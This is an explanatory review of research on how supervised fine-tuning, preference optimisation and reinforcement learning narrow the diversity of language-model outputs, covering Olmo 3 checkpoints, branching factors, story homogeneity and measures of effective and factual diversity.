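Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, programming and stories. They drew 16 answers to each prompt, removed any reasoning that came before an answer, and averaged the embedding distances between the answers.

The checkpoints belong to three lines of training:

- *Think:* SFT on about 2.3 million examples with step-by-step reasoning, all written by two teacher models (QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1), followed by preference optimisation and reinforcement learning.
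- *Instruct:* the same three stages, but with SFT data from more sources and without the reasoning. This line starts from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model.
- *RL-Zero:* reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model. There are six of these models, trained with different rewards or for different lengths of time.

The table gives the share of the base model's diversity that remained after each stage, averaged over the 15 tasks.

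| Latest stage of training | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SFT on two teachers' reasoning | 38% | 38% | – |
| SFT on broader data | – | 62% | – |
| Preference optimisation | 34% | 39% | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 38% | 34% | 93% |

SFT on the two teachers' answers removed 62% of the base model's diversity. Karouzos and colleagues list the Instruct line as losing 38% at SFT, but that loss is relative to the base model. The Instruct model started from the model already trained on the teachers' answers, and its diversity rose from 38% to 62% of the base model's. A second round of ordinary SFT, on broader data, therefore recovered about two fifths of the diversity that the first round had removed.

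This would be expected if SFT moves a model towards its data, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that SFT always narrows outputs. But the gain varied by task. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the average distance rose from 0.12 to 0.33, close to the base model's 0.35. On stories it rose only from 0.24 to 0.28, about half the base model's 0.54. Diversity fell on two tasks, following precise instructions and answering difficult user requests.

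The two datasets also differed in more than their number of sources, since the Instruct data left out the reasoning and included examples of calling software functions. Training a narrowed model on almost any new data might also make its outputs slightly more diverse. Fine-tuning the base model directly on the Instruct data would separate these effects.

Karouzos and colleagues report no loss values, so their results can't show whether checkpoints that fitted their data better produced less varied outputs. They attribute the drop in diversity in the Think line to maximum-likelihood training on narrow data, but they infer that the data are narrow from their sources and did not measure how varied they were. Olmo 3's data are public, so other researchers could measure both the loss and the diversity of the data.

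The sampling temperature of 0.6 may also exaggerate the losses. Suppose a base model chooses equally between two kinds of answer, and a fine-tuned model chooses them 80% and 20% of the time. At temperature 1, the probability that two answers differ in kind is 0.50 for the base model and 0.32 for the fine-tuned one, a drop of 36%. If a temperature of 0.6 acted on the choice as a whole, the base model would still split evenly, but the fine-tuned model would split 91% to 9%, and the drop would be 67%. Karouzos and colleagues found that the base model's diversity was about 11% lower at 0.6 than at its recommended settings. They didn't repeat the check on the post-trained models, where the effect could be larger.

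### The branching factor

Another way to study released models is to measure how widely they spread their probability at each step. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, use the exponential of the average entropy per token, which they call the branching factor:

branching factor = exp(entropy of the response / number of tokens)

The branching factor is the perplexity of a model's own output. Small differences in it compound over a long response. For 100 tokens, a factor of 2 gives about 10³⁰ equally likely responses, and a factor of 1.2 about 80 million.

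The study sampled 50 responses per prompt at temperature 1, excluding the least likely tokens that together held a tenth of the probability at each step. In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, the base models' branching factors were roughly two to five times those of the post-trained versions. The gap could be much larger at the start of a response, for example 12 versus 1.2. Post-training affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of information in the prompt did.

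Post-training causes only part of this concentration. The branching factor also tended to fall over the course of a response in both base and post-trained models, even when the prompt was a string of random characters. When Yang and colleagues replaced the start of a response with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then fell again. A model seems to become more predictable as it conditions on its own text, and post-training lowers the branching factor at which this decline starts.

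Yang and colleagues also measured the branching factor after separate training stages on a story-writing task. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo series, SFT reduced it by 42% and preference optimisation by 21%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, SFT reduced it by 15% and preference optimisation by 26%. In another series of released checkpoints, the branching factor fell from 4.05 to 2.35 after SFT and then to 2.17 after the next stage, whether that was preference optimisation or reinforcement learning.

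SFT therefore caused most of the narrowing in the Think line of Olmo 3, the smaller OLMo 2 and the third series, but not in the larger OLMo 2. But the branching factor doesn't separate wording from meaning, so part of each drop may reflect more predictable phrasing rather than fewer kinds of story.

### Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning

The Olmo 3 Instruct model's diversity fell from 62% to 34% of the base model's level over the two training stages after SFT. Neither stage minimises cross-entropy on example responses, so a closer fit to such examples can't have directly caused the drop.

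Preference optimisation can narrow a model even when people's preferences are weak. A common version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), aims at the same result as reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the initial model:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model writes four genres equally often, and people prefer a fantasy story to one from any other genre 57% of the time. In the standard preference model behind DPO, this corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.3. With β at 0.1, a typical value, the probability of fantasy relative to each other genre rises by a factor of e³, or about 20. Fantasy then makes up 87% of the stories, and the entropy of the genre falls from 2 bits to 0.76, even though the model never trained on a narrow set of stories.

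In Olmo 3, preference optimisation removed over a third of the Instruct model's remaining diversity, but only about a tenth of the Think model's. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the Think model was already so uniform that its preferred and rejected kinds of response were both close to its usual answer, so this stage had little to change. That is plausible, but the preference data also differed. The Instruct data included longer conversations and pairs that a GPT model had judged.

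The effect of preference optimisation also varied widely by task. In the Instruct line, it reduced diversity by 53% of the base level on one set of news summaries and by only 9% on stories, while diversity rose on GSM8K.

The effect of reinforcement learning depended on the starting model. It slightly raised average diversity in the Think line and slightly lowered it in the Instruct line. The largest drop was on GSM8K, where the Instruct model's diversity fell by 37% of the base level. The reward for that task depends on a correct final answer, and Karouzos and colleagues think the model concentrated on its most reliable method.

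The 93% figure for RL-Zero doesn't establish that reinforcement learning is harmless without SFT, because most of these models also changed less in other ways. They solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. A language model acting as judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. One exception, a model trained for longer on programming, raised the success rate on HumanEval from 1.6% to 66.5%, and its programs remained as varied as the base model's by embedding distance. The embedding distance was measured on failed programs as well as working ones, so it doesn't show that the working ones were equally varied.

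These results are compatible with those of Kirk and colleagues, whose reward reflected preferences about the whole answer, including its style. Most of the RL-Zero rewards depend on whether an answer is correct or follows an instruction. Rewarding a model only for solving equations does little to favor one kind of story over another.

### Chat templates and other effects of format

Chat software normally wraps each request in a template, a fixed set of markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. Researchers usually test base models without a template. Yang and colleagues used the official templates for post-trained models, so the gaps they report combine the effects of training and format. Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Yun and colleagues, *The Price of Format*, as evidence that templates themselves reduce diversity.

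An experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that a few words can narrow a base model's output. They had the base model Llama 3 70B write most of each response. Whenever it gave no next token a high probability, the much smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct supplied a word. Most of these substitutions came early in the response, and the base model's branching factor then dropped. They conclude that post-training mainly leads a model to use stock openings such as "Sure", which steer it onto predictable paths it already learned in pretraining.

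This result fits Fortier and colleagues' view that fine-tuning brings out a base model's existing preferences. But the procedure replaces the base model's choices exactly where that model is least certain, so the procedure itself may cause part of the drop. The result also doesn't show that the base and chat models have the same range of answers.

In the Olmo 3 study, Karouzos and colleagues tested format differently, by supplying an empty reasoning section so that the Think models answered immediately. They write that this recovered no diversity. It made little difference on most tasks, but their scores show a large recovery on summaries. For the final Think model, the average distance rose from 0.16 to 0.32 on one set, from 0.09 to 0.22 on another and from 0.09 to 0.17 on the third. The summaries also became worse. On the second set, a judge preferred them to the reference summaries 50%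 of the time, down from 98%. Some of the added diversity therefore probably came from poor summarising, but the claim that format has no effect is too strong.

The chat format is unlikely to be the main cause of narrowing. Both Olmo 3 lines use one, yet after SFT one line had 38% of the base model's diversity and the other had 62%. In the SimpleStories experiment by Springer and colleagues, output diversity followed the diversity of the training stories. A template may matter mostly because it triggers the behaviour learned in post-training, with the training data and rewards determining how narrow that behaviour is. Sampling the same post-trained model with and without its template would show how much the template contributes.

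### Larger models

Springer and colleagues ran their story test on released Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion. They compared each base model with the same developer's instruction-tuned version. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger instruction-tuned models wrote less varied ones, so the gap grew with size.

They also tried to get more variety by having the model brainstorm ideas before writing, or by having it write several stories in the same conversation with an instruction to make them different. Both methods left a substantial gap in diversity between base and instruction-tuned models. Diversity still fell with model size, except when Llama models wrote several stories together, where the stories were about equally varied at all sizes.

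*NoveltyBench* supports the half of this finding that concerns instruction-tuned models. Most of its 1,100 open-ended prompts come from real conversations with ChatGPT. Two answers count as distinct if a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other, and the usefulness score gives no credit for repeats. These are the results for models whose sizes are public:

| Model | Parameters | Distinct answers out of 10 | Usefulness (out of 10) |
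|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 3.25 | 3.93 |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 5.10 | 3.24 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | 3.20 | 3.39 |

The trend has exceptions. The largest Llama model gave more distinct answers than the 70-billion-parameter one, and GPT-4o gave slightly more than the smaller GPT-4o mini (2.88 against 2.65). The Llama models come from three releases, so they differ in more than size.

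Poor answers may account for some of the small models' variety. The smallest Llama model gave the most distinct answers but had the lowest usefulness score of the five. This can't be the whole explanation, because the smallest Gemma model had both the most distinct answers and the highest usefulness score in its family.

Springer and colleagues attribute the trend to larger models fitting the post-training data more tightly. Larger models generally reach a lower loss on the same data, and the trend is reversed among base models, so larger models aren't simply more predictable in everything they write. But the main paper gives no losses for the released models. The explanation rests on the correlation between likelihood and diversity in the researchers' own small models, whose outputs didn't become steadily less varied with size after SFT.

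The released Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models also went through preference optimisation as well as SFT. This could narrow a large model more than a small one if the large model learns the preferences better. A tighter fit is therefore a reasonable but untested guess at what causes the size effect in these models. A good test would fine-tune base models of several sizes on the same data and measure held-out loss and diversity before any preference training.

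Fitting the post-training data more closely can make a model's outputs as narrow as that data, but no narrower. If the outputs are narrower, something else must be involved.

### Outputs narrower than the training data

Wu and Farnia (*Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, 2026) looked for a shortfall in diversity relative to the training data in three families of models whose training data is public: OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo. They took short passages from the data, gave a model the first three to five tokens, and compared its next few tokens with the original continuation. They measured conditional entropy, which is the variety in the continuations that the opening tokens don't account for. They calculated it from embeddings of 20,000 pairs of openings and continuations, then converted it to an effective number of continuations.

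| Continuations | OLMo | Pythia | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 339 | 263 | 260 |
| Model, ordinary sampling | 297 | 242 | 239 |
| Model, least likely tokens cut off | 287 | 232 | 230 |
| Model, always the most likely token | 219 | 176 | 179 |

Even with ordinary sampling, the models' continuations were 8% to 12% less varied than the data. The gap remained in larger models of up to 7 billion parameters and in continuations of up to 64 tokens. Always choosing the most likely token made the gap several times as large, so a developer's choice of sampling method can reduce variety more than the model itself does.

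The result shows that cross-entropy training can leave a model's outputs somewhat less diverse than its data, but it isn't direct evidence about post-training, because these were pretrained models continuing pretraining text. It also seems to conflict with Cao and colleagues' finding that base models' outputs tend to have higher entropy than their loss on human text, though the two measures are quite different. Token entropy rises whenever a model spreads probability more evenly over possible next words, while an embedding-based measure may treat many odd word choices as nearly the same. Wu and Farnia also used only one continuation per opening, so they could only estimate the variety of answers to a single prompt from answers to similar prompts.

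A much larger mismatch appears in stories from current chat models. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think for a story, using five versions of the request, such as "Write a story." Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51% of the stories, "keeper" in 48% and the name "Elias" in 27%. The other words were the names Mara and Elara and six occupations, including clockmaker and librarian.

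Hamilton and Mimno chose the 11 words because they were common in these stories, so a high percentage is unsurprising. The comparison with other text is more informative. The table shows how often four of the words appear per million words.

| Word | Models' stories | Published novels | Fiction in Olmo 3's pretraining data | Fiction in Olmo 3's post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
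| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

About 3,050 of the 78,958 stories in Olmo 3's post-training data, or just under 4%, include any of the 11 words. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that models don't simply reproduce the dominant patterns in their data.

This conclusion may go too far, because SFT teaches a model which responses go with which prompts. Most of the stories come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and many are fan fiction about existing characters. A model learns little from such stories about how to answer a bare request, one that specifies nothing about the story. Suppose 2,000 of the 78,958 stories answered bare requests, and 88% of those contained one of the words. Those 1,760 stories would be only about 2% of the total, but a model that fitted the data perfectly would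 use one of the words in 88% of its answers to bare requests. Hamilton and Mimno found that the lighthouse stories were concentrated among generic fiction, which fits this account, but they didn't count the answers to bare requests separately.

Preference data are another possible cause. The 11 words appeared in 3.0% of the stories used for SFT, 8.0% of those used for preference optimisation and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that developers' training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which would leave gentle, generic stories as the safe choice.

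By the formula for preference optimisation, with β at 0.1, a reward difference of about 0.55 would be enough to raise the share of such stories from 3% to 88%. A difference of that size corresponds to people preferring them 63% of the time. But the effect of preference optimisation depends on whether the words are more common in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones, and Hamilton and Mimno counted them only in the preferred ones.

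The stage-by-stage results point more towards SFT, at least for Olmo 3 Think. When Karouzos and colleagues gave that line of models creative-writing prompts, nearly nine tenths of the drop in diversity came at SFT. But each prompt supplied a premise, and a model might respond differently when it has to invent everything itself. Asking each public checkpoint for a story without supplying a premise would show at which stage lighthouses become common.

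## How much of the lost diversity was worth having

A base model's outputs vary partly because many of them are wrong, off topic or incoherent, and fine-tuning is meant in part to remove such answers. Karouzos and colleagues say that Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) see the loss of diversity as just quality control. If this view is right, much of the narrowing in released models is an improvement.

### Diversity among correct answers

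To test this view, Karouzos and colleagues used the six Olmo 3 tasks whose answers software can check. They calculated the average embedding distance for each prompt over all 16 answers and over only the correct ones, leaving out prompts with fewer than two correct answers. If a model becomes less varied only because it makes fewer mistakes, the average for correct answers should stay the same, so any fall in it means the correct answers themselves have become less varied.

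On GSM8K, for example, the distance between all answers fell from 0.172 for the base model to 0.078 for the final Instruct model, a drop of 0.094. The distance between correct answers fell from 0.135 to 0.074, a drop of 0.061, so about 65% of the drop remains after excluding incorrect answers. The table gives the same calculation for each task and the shares that Karouzos and colleagues report.

| Task | All answers, base → Instruct | Correct answers, base → Instruct | Share of the fall that remains | Share reported |
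|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% | 83.4% |
| MATH, algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% | 57–64% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% | 57–64% |
| MATH, geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% | 57–64% |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% | 38% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% | under 10% |

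The two sets of shares differ most on MBPP, perhaps because the reported shares average over models or prompts differently. IFEval has the highest share in both sets and HumanEval the lowest, but neither extreme is very reliable. The base model solved only 14% of the HumanEval problems within 16 attempts, so its figure for correct programs comes from at most 23 of the 164 problems, probably the easiest ones. The Instruct model's figure covers nearly all of them. On IFEval, the software checks only whether an answer meets the stated format requirements, so a rambling answer in the right format counts as correct. Some of the 83.4% may therefore be diversity that wasn't worth having.

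The programming results also depend on how one compares programs. Compared by syntax tree instead of by embedding, the post-trained models' working MBPP programs were clearly more alike than the base model's. The average distance between working programs was 0.93 for the base model, 0.69 for the final Instruct model and 0.59 for the final Think model.

There was less diversity to lose in mathematics. The base model's correct GSM8K answers had a Vendi score of 1.7, meaning fewer than two effectively different answers, and the Think model's scored 1.3. By this measure, even the base model mostly solved each problem in one way, though the embeddings it uses may miss some differences in method.

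### Counting distinct good outputs

A user who asks for 32 ideas may care more about how many different good ones there are than about how varied the good ones are. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures this number and calls it "effective semantic diversity".

Their programming test has 108 prompts, each of which specifies a program's input but not what the program should do with it. A program is valid if it runs without errors and returns a result on every test input. Two valid programs count as the same if they return the same results. The score is the number of different valid programs divided by the 32 that the model wrote.

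For stories, they used 100 writing prompts and had GPT-4.1 mini rate each story's quality and the similarity of pairs, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The score for a pair is

quality of the first × quality of the second × (1 − similarity)

Shypula and colleagues found that post-trained models generally had higher effective diversity than base models on both tests. In programming, the valid programs from preference-tuned models (those trained with preference optimisation or reinforcement learning) were more repetitive than those from SFT models. But the preference-tuned models wrote so many more valid programs that they still produced more distinct ones.

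The next table gives the story results, multiplied by 100, for two Llama 3.1 base models and the Tulu 3 models built on them. The prompts contained no example stories.

| Model | Quality | Diversity, ignoring quality | Effective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, base | 32.2 | 69.7 | 9.9 |
| After SFT | 58.6 | 60.2 | 19.8 |
| After preference optimisation | 88.8 | 30.7 | 18.1 |
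| After reinforcement learning | 90.7 | 24.8 | 19.0 |
| 70 billion parameters, base | 56.1 | 59.9 | 18.0 |
| After SFT | 68.3 | 56.8 | 22.8 |
| After preference optimisation | 90.2 | 24.9 | 17.9 |
| After reinforcement learning | 92.0 | 21.2 | 16.0 |

In the smaller family, ordinary diversity fell by almost two thirds during post-training, while effective diversity nearly doubled. The formula multiplies by quality twice, so raising quality from 32 to 91 increases the score about eightfold, more than offsetting the drop in diversity. If quality counted only once, the base model and the final model would both score about 22. The size of the benefit therefore depends on how much weight a user gives to quality.

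In the larger family, the base model already wrote better stories, so post-training had less room to improve them. The final model's effective diversity was slightly lower than the base model's. SFT gave the highest score in both families.

Preference tuning did better than SFT for stories in the statistical tests by Shypula and colleagues, but the individual scores in their appendix don't show this advantage. In 21 comparisons between models from the same family with the same type of prompt, the preference-tuned model scored higher in 10 and the SFT model in 11. SFT models outscored base models much more clearly, in 11 of 12 comparisons. But Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 models scored below their base models in all six comparisons, and the judge gave many of their stories low marks for quality.

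These results can be consistent with the falls in diversity found elsewhere, because which model produces more variety depends on the number of samples. Suppose a base model can write 200 kinds of good program, but only 20% of its attempts work. A fine-tuned model can write 15 kinds, and 80% of its attempts work. If each model's working programs are spread evenly across its kinds, 32 attempts yield about 6 different good programs from the base model and 12 from the fine-tuned one. With 1,000 attempts, the base model yields about 127 and the fine-tuned model 15. The fine-tuned model therefore offers more variety to someone who reads a few answers, while the base model offers more to someone who can generate thousands and filter them automatically.

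It may be possible to keep the base model's ideas without its poor execution. In *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) sample answers from a base model and have the instruction-tuned version rewrite them. They filter the rewrites for safety and instruction-following, then use those that pass to build data for preference optimisation. The method assumes that some base-model answers contain a good idea in unsuitable wording. Filtering the original answers would discard those ideas as errors.

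### Variety of factual claims

Variety matters in factual writing too, since two accurate essays on the same subject can mention different things. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) asked 27 instruction-tuned models about 155 topics, including nuclear weapons and the Berlin Wall, using 200 prompts per topic, such as a request for an essay. A language model split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, and a classifier helped group claims that imply one another. The diversity score is the effective number of different claims. To compare the models fairly, Wright and colleagues reduced each model's sample until it covered about the same share of the claims that model could make.

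Among models released from late 2022 to 2025, newer ones made more varied claims in the Llama, Gemma and OpenAI families, but not in the Qwen family. The most varied model, GPT-5, had an average diversity score of 2,621 per topic. The top 40 pages of a Google search scored 3,110, or 18.7% more, and Wright and colleagues consider this gap a minimum because the search pages were a less complete sample. Giving models passages from search results raised their scores by an average of about 660, from 940.

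The rise is encouraging for people who use chat models to learn about a subject, but it doesn't show that post-training has stopped narrowing outputs. Wright and colleagues tested no base models, and they measured diversity across 200 prompts per topic rather than across repeated answers to one prompt. More detailed answers could also raise the score without offering a wider range of views.

Wright and colleagues also didn't check whether the claims were true. A wrong date counts as a new claim, so the original objection applies here too. Such errors may help explain why small models scored about 220 higher than medium-sized ones, and large models about 190 lower. Wright and colleagues suggest instead that large models memorise more, which narrows what they write about a topic.

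The effect of model size seems to depend on what researchers count as diversity. Springer and colleagues found that larger instruction-tuned models wrote less varied stories, whereas Shypula and colleagues, who gave less credit to poor outputs, found higher effective diversity in larger models. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) measured word overlap among each model's poems. The two smallest Qwen3 models had the most overlap of any models tested, while Olmo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters had almost identical scores.

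### When the measures disagree

Many estimates of lost diversity rely on a single embedding score. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares this score with 24 other measures of meaning, vocabulary, grammar, layout and style, and with people's similarity ratings for 90 pairs of responses. The embedding score had a correlation of 0.42 with ratings of similarity in meaning. Matching the responses sentence by sentence, with the same embedding model, raised the correlation to 0.61. For ratings of similarity in form (how the responses were written), the single embedding score's correlation was only 0.14 and not statistically significant.

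Qiu and colleagues then tested 15 open models, one from each of five families in each year from 2024 to 2026. Over those years, a model's answers to the same prompt became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while answers from different models became less alike on 14 of 21. Even measures of meaning gave conflicting results, with different models' answers moving 10% closer together by whole-response embeddings but 9.6% further apart by sentence matching.

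The growing similarity within each model and the rise in factual claims that Wright and colleagues found could both be true, because the two studies prompted models differently. Qiu and colleagues repeated identical prompts, while Wright and colleagues varied the wording. A model could give nearly the same answer every time it receives one prompt, yet respond to each of 200 differently worded prompts with different facts. The two studies also tested different models over different periods.

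Embedding scores can also exaggerate narrowing. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a 2025 paper that reported striking similarity among models' answers to open-ended requests. The 2025 paper used answers to unrelated prompts as its baseline, and much of the similarity it found came simply from answering the same prompt. The re-examination doesn't settle whether the effect is real, but it suggests a problem with comparing base and fine-tuned models. Base models often wander off topic, which increases the distance between their answers. Fine-tuning that keeps answers on topic would reduce this distance even if the number of ideas stayed the same.

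Word overlap and embeddings, the usual measures of diversity, can also miss a loss of variety. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper, found that the emotional arcs and openings of stories became less varied even under training methods designed to preserve diversity. Its preliminary explanation is that training amplifies hidden preferences for certain patterns. Readers may well notice that every story starts the same way, even if the wording and subject differ.

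### Where narrowing has a cost

Losing diversity does little harm when a user wants one good answer, such as a summary of a news article, and the model gives it. When summarizing articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the final Instruct model in the Olmo 3 study kept only 26% of the base model's diversity. But a judge preferred its summaries to the reference summaries 95% of the time, compared with 48% for the base model's.

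Diversity does matter for repeated sampling, because extra attempts help only if they differ. On GSM8K, taking a majority vote over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but the Think model's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. The Think model's small gain mattered little, since one of its answers was already more reliable than the base model's majority vote. The harm from lost diversity is clearer between models of equal accuracy. On MATH algebra problems, one of the RL-Zero models and the Think model without its reasoning both got about 49% right on the first attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as varied, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

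A judge preferred stories from both final Olmo 3 models to the base model's about 97% of the time, but the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to 2.6. Someone who asks for a single story gets a better one, while a teacher whose whole class uses the same prompt gets many versions of a few stories. Preference ratings don't measure this loss of diversity because the judge compares individual stories, not collections.

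Lost diversity may matter most on questions where people reasonably disagree. On PRISM, a set of conversations that includes contested topics, both final Olmo 3 models had only 22% of the base model's embedding diversity. The NLI score, which measures logical conflict between answers, fell much less, from 1.09 to 1.04 for the Think model and 0.95 for the Instruct model. But some of the remaining contradictions may just be incoherence. Karouzos and colleagues also point out that a model can vary its answers widely and still leave out whole perspectives.

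Variety of claims has the same limitation. Wright and colleagues found that for five of the eight countries they examined, models reproduced a wider range of claims from English Wikipedia than from Wikipedia in the local language. They asked their questions in English, but a person who did the same would still learn less about how people in those countries describe their own history.

Narrowing can also make a model settle on a wrong answer. The base model gave a correct answer at least once in 16 attempts on 28.5% of the misconception questions in TruthfulQA, while the final Think model did so on 19.3%. First-attempt accuracy also fell, from 10.0% to 8.6%, so the lost variety included correct answers, and losing it did not make the model more reliable.
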